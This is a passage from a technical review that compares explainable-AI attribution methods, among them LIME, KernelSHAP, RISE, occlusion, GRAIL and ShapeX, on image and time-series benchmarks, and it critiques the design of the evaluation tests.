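| Patch deletion, lower is better | 5.376 | 5.140 | 5.785 | 6.140 | 4.759 | 4.727 |
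| Max-sensitivity, lower is steadier | 0.937 | 0.897 | 0.848 | 0.994 | 0.916 | 0.924 |

Pixel flipping is a deletion test that stops after removing 20% of the pixels. Patch deletion removes squares of 39 × 39 pixels. Both use the network's raw class scores, so their values can't be compared between networks.

Most of the differences between LIME and KernelSHAP are small, and in pixel flipping they are never more than about 3%. Which method did better also depends on the network. Across eight measures, including two that the table omits, KernelSHAP did better on all of them for ViT-B/16 and on six for ResNet-50, while LIME did better on seven for VGG-16. KernelSHAP's larger budget may have helped it on the first two networks, but it did not put KernelSHAP ahead on VGG-16.

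The largest gap is in the top 1,000 pixels, where KernelSHAP leads by 0.14 on ViT-B/16 and 0.10 on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, the highest-scoring superpixel typically covers a little over 1,000 pixels, so this measure mostly shows whether one superpixel lies on the object. If SLIC had produced all 80 superpixels, their average size would be 627 pixels. Either SLIC produced fewer, or large superpixels tend to score highest because removing them takes away more of the image. Long time segments have the same advantage unless the method divides their scores by their length.

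KernelSHAP and LIME had closer results on Pascal VOC, a second collection of photographs. In 2,743 tests on ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP's peak lay on the object 79.3% of the time and LIME's 78.5% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Superpixels in a test made for pixels

The impressive peak scores depend partly on a rule for ties. All pixels in a superpixel have the same score, so the highest point of a LIME or KernelSHAP map is a whole region. Quantus, the software library behind these tests, counts a hit if any pixel of that region touches the object. To check the effect, *Playing the Network Backward* also calculates the hit rate for a single pixel drawn at random from the region:

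| Method, on ViT-B/16 | Any tied pixel counts | One random tied pixel |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 |
| LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.873 |

LRP-γ is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer. LRP-γ gives almost every pixel a different score, so the rule does not affect it, and it moves from third place to first.

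Nishankar and colleagues also used Quantus, so LIME's good peak scores in their benchmark probably benefited from the same rule.

Pixel flipping puts superpixel methods at a disadvantage, because a method with a separate score for every pixel can damage the texture of the whole image at once, while LIME has to remove one region after another. On VGG-16, LIME's pixel-flipping result was 60% worse than the best result for LRP-γ. With patch deletion, where every method has to remove whole squares, it was only 15% worse. Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse, and its results on both tests were close to LIME's. But on ViT-B/16, LIME trailed the best method by more than 20% on both tests, so the size of the removed pieces doesn't fully explain LIME's worse results.

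*Playing the Network Backward* tuned most of the competing methods on 50 validation images but ran LIME and KernelSHAP at one fixed setting each. This is another reason their comparison with the other methods is uneven, but it doesn't affect the comparison between LIME and KernelSHAP.

The paper also repeated the weight-randomisation test, replacing the weights of VGG-16's layers with random numbers. The edges in LIME's and KernelSHAP's maps still closely matched those in the original maps, with correlations of about 0.86, but the rank correlations of the scores were 0.26 for LIME and 0.08 for KernelSHAP. The edges come from the superpixels, so a map of a network with random weights can still look like a sensible outline of the object. On ResNet-50, randomisation made the output independent of the superpixels, and both methods correctly returned blank maps.

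### Attributions that survive noise

Max-sensitivity gives one number per map, which doesn't show which parts of the map are stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify single pixels instead:

1. Add random noise to the image 100 times and compute an attribution for each copy.
2. In each attribution, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
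3. Certify a pixel if it gets the same mark in clearly more than 75% of the copies, and otherwise abstain.

A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter a certified mark. The limit on the change is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the threshold of 75%, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R limits the total length of the change over all pixels. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, it allows each value to move by less than a tenth of one grey level. The guarantee also applies to the combined result of the noisy copies, and a single ordinary RISE or occlusion map has no such protection.

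Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods, including RISE and occlusion but not LIME or SHAP, on five networks using 100 images. RISE had the highest share of certified pixels when the methods altered the image itself. Occlusion had a high share only when it masked the network's last feature maps, which isn't possible with a black box.

They attribute the difference to random masking, but the settings also differed in several other ways. RISE used 6,000 masks per explanation, while occlusion used 729 window positions. RISE's grid cells were about 37 pixels wide and occlusion's window was 16, so RISE's maps were smoother from the start. RISE also kept each cell with a probability of only 0.1, which favours parts that are sufficient on their own.

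Anani and colleagues tested localisation by joining four photographs of different classes into one picture and measuring what share of the certified top pixels lay in the photograph of the class they were explaining. Random marks would put 25% there. With K = 10%, RISE, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation all came close to 100%, although occlusion certified few pixels.

In the deletion test on ResNet-18, confidence dropped most steeply for RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation. Each step of the test sets to zero the pixels that a method has certified as important, so more of the image is removed per step for methods that certify more pixels. These two methods had the highest certification rates, so their steep drops partly reflect the stability that those rates already measure. Comparing methods at equal numbers of removed pixels would give better evidence of faithfulness.

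The same test also produced a clear false positive. When plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation were applied to the last feature maps, they located the right photograph no better than chance, yet removing their certified pixels made the network's confidence fall steeply. Their maps were nearly constant grids, and Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a grid pattern disrupts the network regardless of where the object is.

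### Do the methods agree with one another?

Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of explainable AI (XAI) techniques*, compared LIME, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and a method called PEEK on 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs. They explained two networks, VGG16 and a smaller convolutional network of their own. All four methods tended to mark features that make sense to a person, such as the animal's outline, face and eyes, but they showed "only marginal consensus" on which features were critical.

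Maps can thus disagree and each still look plausible to a person, as when one marks the eyes and another the outline of the ears. The disagreement doesn't show which map is wrong, or whether any of them is. LIME was the only one of the four methods that removes parts of the image, so the methods didn't share a set of parts or a function v, and their differences can't be traced to interactions between parts. As in the larger benchmark, the results also depended on the network. Grad-CAM was stable on VGG16 but inconsistent on the smaller network.

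### What holds across the studies

RISE's stability is the most consistent result. Both studies that included RISE found it, using different measures and kinds of noise on a total of 12 networks, counting ViT-B/16 once. Both probably overstated its stability, one because of the background in RISE's maps and the other because of RISE's large masks and budget, so the size of its lead is uncertain. No comparable result shows that RISE is more faithful. It had the highest faithfulness estimate of the three removal-based methods on six of eight networks, but that measure was inconclusive.

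LIME's highest attribution usually falls on the object. On the ImageNet-S photographs, its hit rate was at least 0.80 for every network, with hits measured against bounding boxes in one study and exact outlines in the other. The rule for ties accounts for part of this hit rate. Only 54% to 60% of LIME's total attribution lay inside the outline. Neither figure shows that the network relied on the marked region.

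Absolute scores don't carry over from one study to another. Two studies measured LIME's max-sensitivity on versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16:

| Network | Nishankar and colleagues | *Playing the Network Backward* |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.68 | 0.94 |

The second study looked for the largest change among 50 altered copies of each image and the first among only three, so the second should have found larger values if everything else had been equal. The studies also differed in the noise, the scaling of the maps and probably LIME's settings. A max-sensitivity of 0.9 can therefore be judged only against other methods in the same test.

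The ranking of LIME and KernelSHAP reverses between VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, and the ranking of occlusion and LIME reverses between EfficientViT-B1 and the larger EfficientViT-B2. How well occlusion does also depends on the test. It was unstable when judged by certified pixels but excellent at finding the right photograph among four. None of these studies held the image parts, their replacement and the number of model runs constant across the removal-based methods, so they don't show how much of a difference comes from how a method chooses its masks and computes its scores.

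## What studies on time series found

Early comparisons of attribution methods on time series used synthetic data with evidence placed at known positions. Ismail and colleagues released such a benchmark for multichannel recordings in 2020, and *ShapeX* credits them with showing how poorly attribution methods capture importance over time. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023), Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues found the benchmark unsuitable for time series. They used it to generate three datasets with 20 channels and 100 time steps, in which the evidence always lies in the same ten steps of the same ten channels. A ridge classifier, a linear model that ignores the order of the time steps, classified all three perfectly. The benchmark only adds or subtracts a constant at the informative positions, so a model doesn't need to recognise any shape.

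Their results also suggest that the number of segments greatly affects the quality of an explanation. They applied SHAP to ROCKET, a classifier based on random convolutions, in two ways. In the first, they trained a separate model for each channel and explained each model with ten segments. In the second, they joined the channels end to end and explained a single model with 200 segments. On one dataset, both versions of ROCKET were 72% accurate, but the explanations with ten segments scored 0.91 and those with 200 scored 0.16, on a measure where 1 is perfect and random importance scores get 0.05. The models also differed, so the number of segments may not be the only reason for the gap.

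On recordings of a strength exercise, SHAP ranked the wrists and elbows first and the hips last. This order roughly matched how accurately a model could classify the exercise from each channel alone. dCAM, a method for convolutional networks, ranked the hips first. SHAP took 24 hours on this dataset and dCAM took 15 minutes.

### Bird outlines turned into time series

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, built series whose parts they could remove without leaving a gap:

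1. Take a computer-generated bird from FunnyBirds and reduce it to a white silhouette on black.
2. Follow the outline and record each point's distance from the bird's centre. This gives a series of up to 1,251 time steps.
3. Remove one body part, such as a wing, from the picture and convert the new outline in the same way.
4. Take the drop in the classifier's output as the importance of every time step that traced the wing.

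The model therefore receives the outline of a wingless bird instead of a run of zeros. Removing a wing probably changes the outline's length, which would shift all later time steps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed, but this doesn't correct the shift.

The attributions were compared with the known importance using two measures, overlap and separation. Overlap is 1 if the two maps are identical and 0 if they mark entirely different steps. Separation measures how well the scores distinguish important steps from randomly chosen ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP that groups time steps, here into windows that each cover a tenth of the series.

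| Method | Overlap | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| T-SHAP, windows | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.50 |

RISE and LIME located the relevant segments best, but neither came close to the known answer. The standard deviation of the overlap was 0.14 for RISE and about 0.2 for LIME and T-SHAP, so LIME's lead over T-SHAP's windows is small by comparison.

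Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed because it treated every time step as a separate part. That can't be the only reason, because LIME also scored single time steps, and T-SHAP grouped them but its separation was still at chance. LIME's 5,000 altered series were enough to estimate 1,251 coefficients. LIME also drew replacement values at random from a normal distribution, whereas KernelSHAP took them from an average series.

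KernelSHAP's overlap of 0.007 is low enough to suggest a problem with the settings. If a map puts all its weight on ten of 1,251 steps and the true importance is spread evenly, the overlap is 10/1,251 = 0.008. Almost all steps would then be tied at zero, which would also explain a separation of exactly 0.50. The SHAP package has an option that keeps only the ten strongest scores, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't report whether it was on.

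The known answer is itself an occlusion score, with perfect parts and a realistic replacement, so it also favours some methods over others. If either the wings or the tail alone were enough to recognise a bird, both would have a known importance of zero, and correct Shapley values would count as errors. The study did not include occlusion itself.

An experiment on tabular data in the same study shows how strong this effect can be. There, a feature's known importance was the change in output when its value fell by one of 100 levels, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Plain gradients had an overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME.

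The time series classifier was also fairly weak, with an F1 score of 0.63. This doesn't invalidate the known answers, because they describe the model's behaviour. But if a model often gives similar scores to several birds, small changes anywhere in the outline may affect its output, which makes any attribution harder to get right.

### The same birds as images

The study also tested the methods on the silhouettes themselves, using a ResNet50. The background of these pictures is black, so replacing a part with black removes it cleanly.

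| Method | Altered images | Overlap | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 50 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| RISE | 600 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 1,500 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

LIME had the best separation and the worst overlap. Its superpixels separate the bird from the black background, and replacing a black superpixel with black changes nothing, so the background scores zero. This gives LIME good separation even if it ranks the wing, tail and beak wrongly. KernelSHAP used the same superpixels and had the same advantage.

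KernelSHAP ran on 25 altered images, Captum's default, while LIME ran on 1,500, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better when both use the same number. KernelSHAP had higher overlap than LIME despite using far fewer images, but its reported standard deviation of 1.21 is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1 and needs checking.

The results also varied widely around the averages. The overlap for integrated gradients had a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the largest possible value for a measure with this range and average, so most images must have scored either very high or very low.

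### Heartbeats with realistic and crude replacements

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, tested whether the methods' ranking depends on what replaces a removed part. They propose a method that generates its replacements. For a single heartbeat, it works as follows:

1. Divide the beat at boundaries marked by cardiologists into the P wave, the QRS complex (the tall spike), the T wave and the stretches between them.
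2. Describe each region by a few numbers, such as its level, slope and peak height.
3. To remove one of these numbers, draw a new value from normal heartbeats.
4. Generate a new curve that has the chosen numbers and joins the signal on either side. By default, a Gaussian process produces a smooth curve.
5. Compute Owen values for the numbers and add them up within each region.

Removing a QRS complex therefore replaces it with a different but plausible one instead of a flat line. GRAIL also includes an extra part for each region, covering any detail the numbers don't represent, so that the scores add up exactly.

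Menadjiev and colleagues scored GRAIL and 12 other methods by removing each region and computing the rank correlation between the regions' scores and the resulting changes in the model's output. They ran the test twice, with GRAIL's generated replacements and with a crude filler that doesn't depend on the surrounding signal. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match exactly, and a negative one means that the method's ranking tended to be backwards. The table covers 100 real heartbeats and 30 synthetic series.

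| Method | Heartbeats, realistic | Heartbeats, crude | Synthetic, realistic | Synthetic, crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL, given the boundaries | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| GRAIL, finding its own boundaries | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.77 | −0.09 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.66 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 0.49 |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.27 | 0.55 |
| TS-MULE, SAX segments | 0.64 | 0.44 | −0.30 | 0.54 |
| Dynamask | 0.62 | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
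| TS-MULE, equal segments | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.29 | 0.55 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.59 | 0.44 | −0.30 | 0.55 |
| LIMESegment | 0.51 | 0.30 | −0.29 | 0.54 |

On real heartbeats, KernelSHAP and WindowSHAP did well with both kinds of replacement, and LIMESegment did poorly with both. Small differences in score mean little, because LIMESegment's score with realistic replacement rose from 0.51 to 0.59 in a second run on 200 heartbeats. TS-MULE's two versions scored 0.62 and 0.65 in that run.

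On the synthetic series, all 12 competing methods scored negative with realistic replacement and positive with crude replacement, while GRAIL showed the reverse. Both tests used the same network, series and attributions, so a researcher who used only one type of replacement could have reported either GRAIL or its competitors as the clear winner.

The generated replacements may be the cause. The planted patterns in these series sit on independent random noise, which a smooth curve imitates poorly. Replacing a noisy stretch with a smooth curve could make the network respond as if to a planted pattern, so an irrelevant region would appear important. Menadjiev and colleagues' own checks show that the generator fitted the synthetic series much worse than the real heartbeats, so GRAIL's largest lead is on the data where its replacements are least realistic.

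Changing the generator also changed the result. Menadjiev and colleagues tried two neural networks in place of the Gaussian process on synthetic series:

| Generator | Realistic test | Crude test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Diffusion model | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The diffusion model used an eighth as many random orders, so sampling error may explain part of its lower score in the realistic test. Its better score in the crude test is harder to explain this way.

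### How much of GRAIL's lead is real

GRAIL beat every competitor on all six datasets in the realistic test, but that test generates replacements for removed regions the same way GRAIL does. The other methods computed their scores using flat lines, averages or noise as replacements. The test therefore favored GRAIL, as deletion tests favor any method that removes regions the same way the test does.

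Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with 12 other methods on heartbeats using crude replacement, and eight scored higher than GRAIL, including KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and both versions of TS-MULE. These results don't support their claim that GRAIL still performs best on real data with this kind of replacement.

Much of GRAIL's lead also comes from using region boundaries set by experts. When GRAIL had to find the regions itself, its score in the realistic test fell from 0.83 to 0.50, below ten of the 12 competitors. The competitors' scores still used the experts' regions, so this comparison is unfair to GRAIL, but anyone explaining a recording without expert annotations would also have to find the regions.

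On the FordA sensor recordings, which have no annotated regions, the two tests gave very different results. None of GRAIL's competitors scored above 0.10 with realistic replacement, and GRAIL scored 0.05 with crude replacement. KernelSHAP, one of the competitors, scored 0.04 with realistic replacement and 0.41 with crude.

Unlike the other methods in the comparison, GRAIL scores a patient's age and sex together with the signal. For a network that detects a thickened heart muscle, age had the highest score in 62% of 40 cases. Setting age alone to a typical value changed the network's log-odds by 1.15 on average, which confirms that the network relies on it. The QRS complex, the part of the heartbeat where a cardiologist would look, ranked first in 33% of cases with age included and in 58% without it. The explanations that include age would therefore do worse on a test based on the expected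 location, although they describe the network better.

### Faults in mains voltage

Chen and colleagues, whose occlusion maps with uncertainty are described earlier, also compared ordinary occlusion with LIME and KernelSHAP. They used 300 recordings, 20 for each of 15 types of disturbance.

| Measure | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Deletion, lower is better | 0.294 | 0.293 | 0.338 |
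| Insertion, higher is better | 0.450 | 0.451 | 0.457 |
| Share of attribution inside the disturbance | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Overlap with the disturbance | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Monotonicity compares the scores with the effects of removing single windows, so it favours occlusion by design. Surprisingly, occlusion still scored only 0.22. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, so evidence against a disturbance counted as evidence for it.

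Occlusion and LIME scored almost the same on deletion and insertion. KernelSHAP was worst on deletion but slightly ahead on insertion. Chen and colleagues conclude that the occlusion-based methods are more faithful, but for ordinary occlusion almost all the evidence comes from monotonicity. Their version of occlusion that averages 100 sampled networks improved deletion to 0.263 and insertion to 0.461, but it took 7,400 model runs per explanation, compared with 74 for ordinary occlusion and 128 each for LIME and KernelSHAP.

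LIME and KernelSHAP divided the 640-sample recordings into 40 blocks of 16 samples, which left about three model runs per block. This is well below the rough minimum of ten, so the random error in KernelSHAP's scores must have been large. Occlusion used 64-sample windows.

The difference in part size may explain why occlusion overlapped better with the true disturbance. Chen and colleagues separately tested their uncertainty-aware version of occlusion with several window lengths. Shortening the window from 64 samples to 16 lowered its overlap from 0.72 to 0.63, nearly the same as for LIME and KernelSHAP.

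The overall averages also understate the differences between methods. Eight of the 15 disturbances cover nearly the whole recording, so even a random map would overlap with them almost perfectly. Occlusion's average lead of 0.08 over LIME therefore means a lead of about 0.16 on the other seven.

### Keeping only the important steps

ShapeX has the broadest test, covering 112 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of single-channel time series. It finds where its learned patterns match the series being explained and treats each matching stretch as a segment. It then computes approximate Shapley values for the segments, replacing each removed segment with a straight line between its endpoints. To save time, it considers only combinations of connected segments.

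The ShapeX paper's test removes the lowest-scoring time steps first and measures how well the classifier still performs on the rest. If the attribution is good, performance should fall slowly. ShapeX had the highest average performance at every level of removal, ahead of Dynamask, integrated gradients and five other methods. The main comparison did not include LIME, KernelSHAP or ordinary occlusion, so it doesn't show whether learned patterns are better than simpler parts of the series combined with those methods.

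ShapeX was also tested on annotated ECGs, where the correct region to identify was the QRS complex. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for ShapeX, 0.42 for integrated gradients and 0.33 for Dynamask.

An ablation shows why this is weak evidence of faithfulness. One version used the match between the series and the learned patterns directly as the attribution, without Shapley values. The pattern detector had learned from the class labels, so this version did not use the classifier being explained, but it still scored 0.70. A method can therefore do almost as well on this measure by finding what distinguishes the classes in the data, even if the classifier relies on something else. The Shapley values helped more with completeness, raising recall from 0.38 to 0.70.

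The replacement made little difference on the same ECGs. Using zeros instead of a straight line lowered the score only from 0.72 to 0.71.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) uses attributions to discard data before training other classifiers. Its method, drXAI, explains a fast classifier with feature ablation or sampled Shapley values, averages the scores over a sample of the training series, and keeps only the strongest channels or time points. On real datasets, it discarded 80% to 90% of the data, and the new classifiers were about as accurate as those trained on all of it. On synthetic single-channel series, it kept more than 90% of the relevant time points, while conventional selection methods kept at most 33%.

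This is good evidence that the scores find useful data on average. It is weaker evidence that any single explanation is faithful, because errors in individual maps can cancel out in the average. As with retraining after removal, a new classifier may also use information that the original classifier ignored.

Serramazza and colleagues report that an average series works better as a replacement than zeros. They average the series in each class, then average those class averages so that a large class doesn't dominate. If the waves in the recordings are out of step, the average would be nearly flat, and it might differ little from zeros if the data are standardised.

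### Explaining forecasts

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, scored how much the last 128 time steps influenced each of 72 future steps in forecasts by MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model. To test the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring past steps with the dataset's average. A forecast step passed if its value changed enough, and clearly more than when they replaced random or low-scoring steps.

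| Method | Transformer readings | Exchange rates | Influenza cases | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 14% | 17% | 17% | 7% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 84% | 76% | 49% |
| TimeSHAP | 99% | 68% | 44% | 65% |
| NVExplain | 99% | 89% | 67% | 96% |

TimeSHAP was much better than random scores on every dataset. It did better than integrated gradients on transformer readings and weather but worse on exchange rates and influenza. On a second measure, the average change in the forecast as top-ranked steps were removed, TimeSHAP also did better on exchange rates. Which of the two methods did better therefore depended on both the data and the measure.

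Li and colleagues describe TimeSHAP's weather map as fragmented and noisy. Its total variation, which measures how much the scores change between neighbouring cells, was 0.474, compared with 0.010 for NVExplain. Some of the noise may be sampling error, since TimeSHAP's scores varied considerably between runs in its original fraud study. The map was still of some use, since 65% of the forecast steps passed.

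NVExplain's maps are smooth by design. The method measures how fast the model's internal representation changes as its input window moves forward, then adds up these changes, giving older ones less weight. The sums for neighbouring time steps share all but one term, so their scores must be similar. As printed, the formula never scores an older step below a more recent one, yet the published map gives the highest scores to recent steps.

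A map that always ranked the latest time steps first might also do well, because recent values often matter most in a forecast. Li and colleagues compared NVExplain with random scores but not with such a fixed map, so it is unclear how much using the internal representation helps. NVExplain took 2 to 15 seconds and TimeSHAP took 20 to 159, but unlike TimeSHAP, NVExplain needs access to the model's internal representation.

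### Why KernelSHAP comes first in one study and last in another

KernelSHAP's results varied the most between studies:

| Data | Parts KernelSHAP scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bird outlines | up to 1,251 single time steps | ranked the steps no better than chance |
| Mains voltage | 40 blocks, with 128 runs | last on deletion, first on insertion |
| Heartbeats | scores compared over about nine regions | best of the 12 competitors with realistic replacement |

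It did better where there were fewer parts to compare, a pattern that sampling error would produce. The difference between 10 and 200 segments in the 2023 study fits this pattern. But the models, replacements and tests also differed, and none of the recent comparisons varied only the number of parts.

Duplicated evidence is another likely reason. All three studies compare a part's score with the change in output when that part alone is removed. The voltage recordings contain ten cycles, and a steady distortion appears in all of them, so removing one cycle changes the output little. SHAP would still divide the credit among the cycles, and monotonicity would penalise this. The heartbeat test used one beat at a time, so no second beat could supply the same evidence, and SHAP's scores should be closer to the effects of single removals.

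None of the other recent comparisons included RISE, so its top result on the bird outlines has not been replicated. Its soft masks also spread each score over neighbouring time steps, which suits a test where every time step of a wing has the same known importance.

The results for Dynamask are harder to reconcile. In its original tests, it recovered far more of the important cells than integrated gradients did. On the annotated ECGs in the ShapeX study, its recall was only 0.11, compared with 0.32 for integrated gradients. Dynamask needs a target for how much of the series to mark, and too small a target would produce this low recall. The critical-care study preferred Dynamask for its smooth maps, but none of these measures directly rewards smoothness.

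TS-MULE's results with equal and SAX segments differed by at most 0.04 on the heartbeats, which agrees with the earlier finding that equal segments usually do as well as elaborate ones. But ShapeX performed worse on two datasets when equal segments replaced its learned ones. ShapeX learns its segments by training on the class labels, so they contain information about where the classes differ, while SAX and change-point methods use only the shape of the signal.

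The small effect of replacements in ShapeX is compatible with the reversal in GRAIL because the two experiments changed different things. ShapeX changed the replacement inside the attribution method and kept the expert annotations as the correct answer. In GRAIL, Menadjiev and colleagues kept most of the attributions fixed and changed the replacement in the test.

The comparisons of LIME, SHAP and occlusion also average their main results over classes. The tests on planted waves and pulses showed that one class can account for most of a removal score, so a method's average may not reflect how well it explains a rarer or more serious diagnosis.
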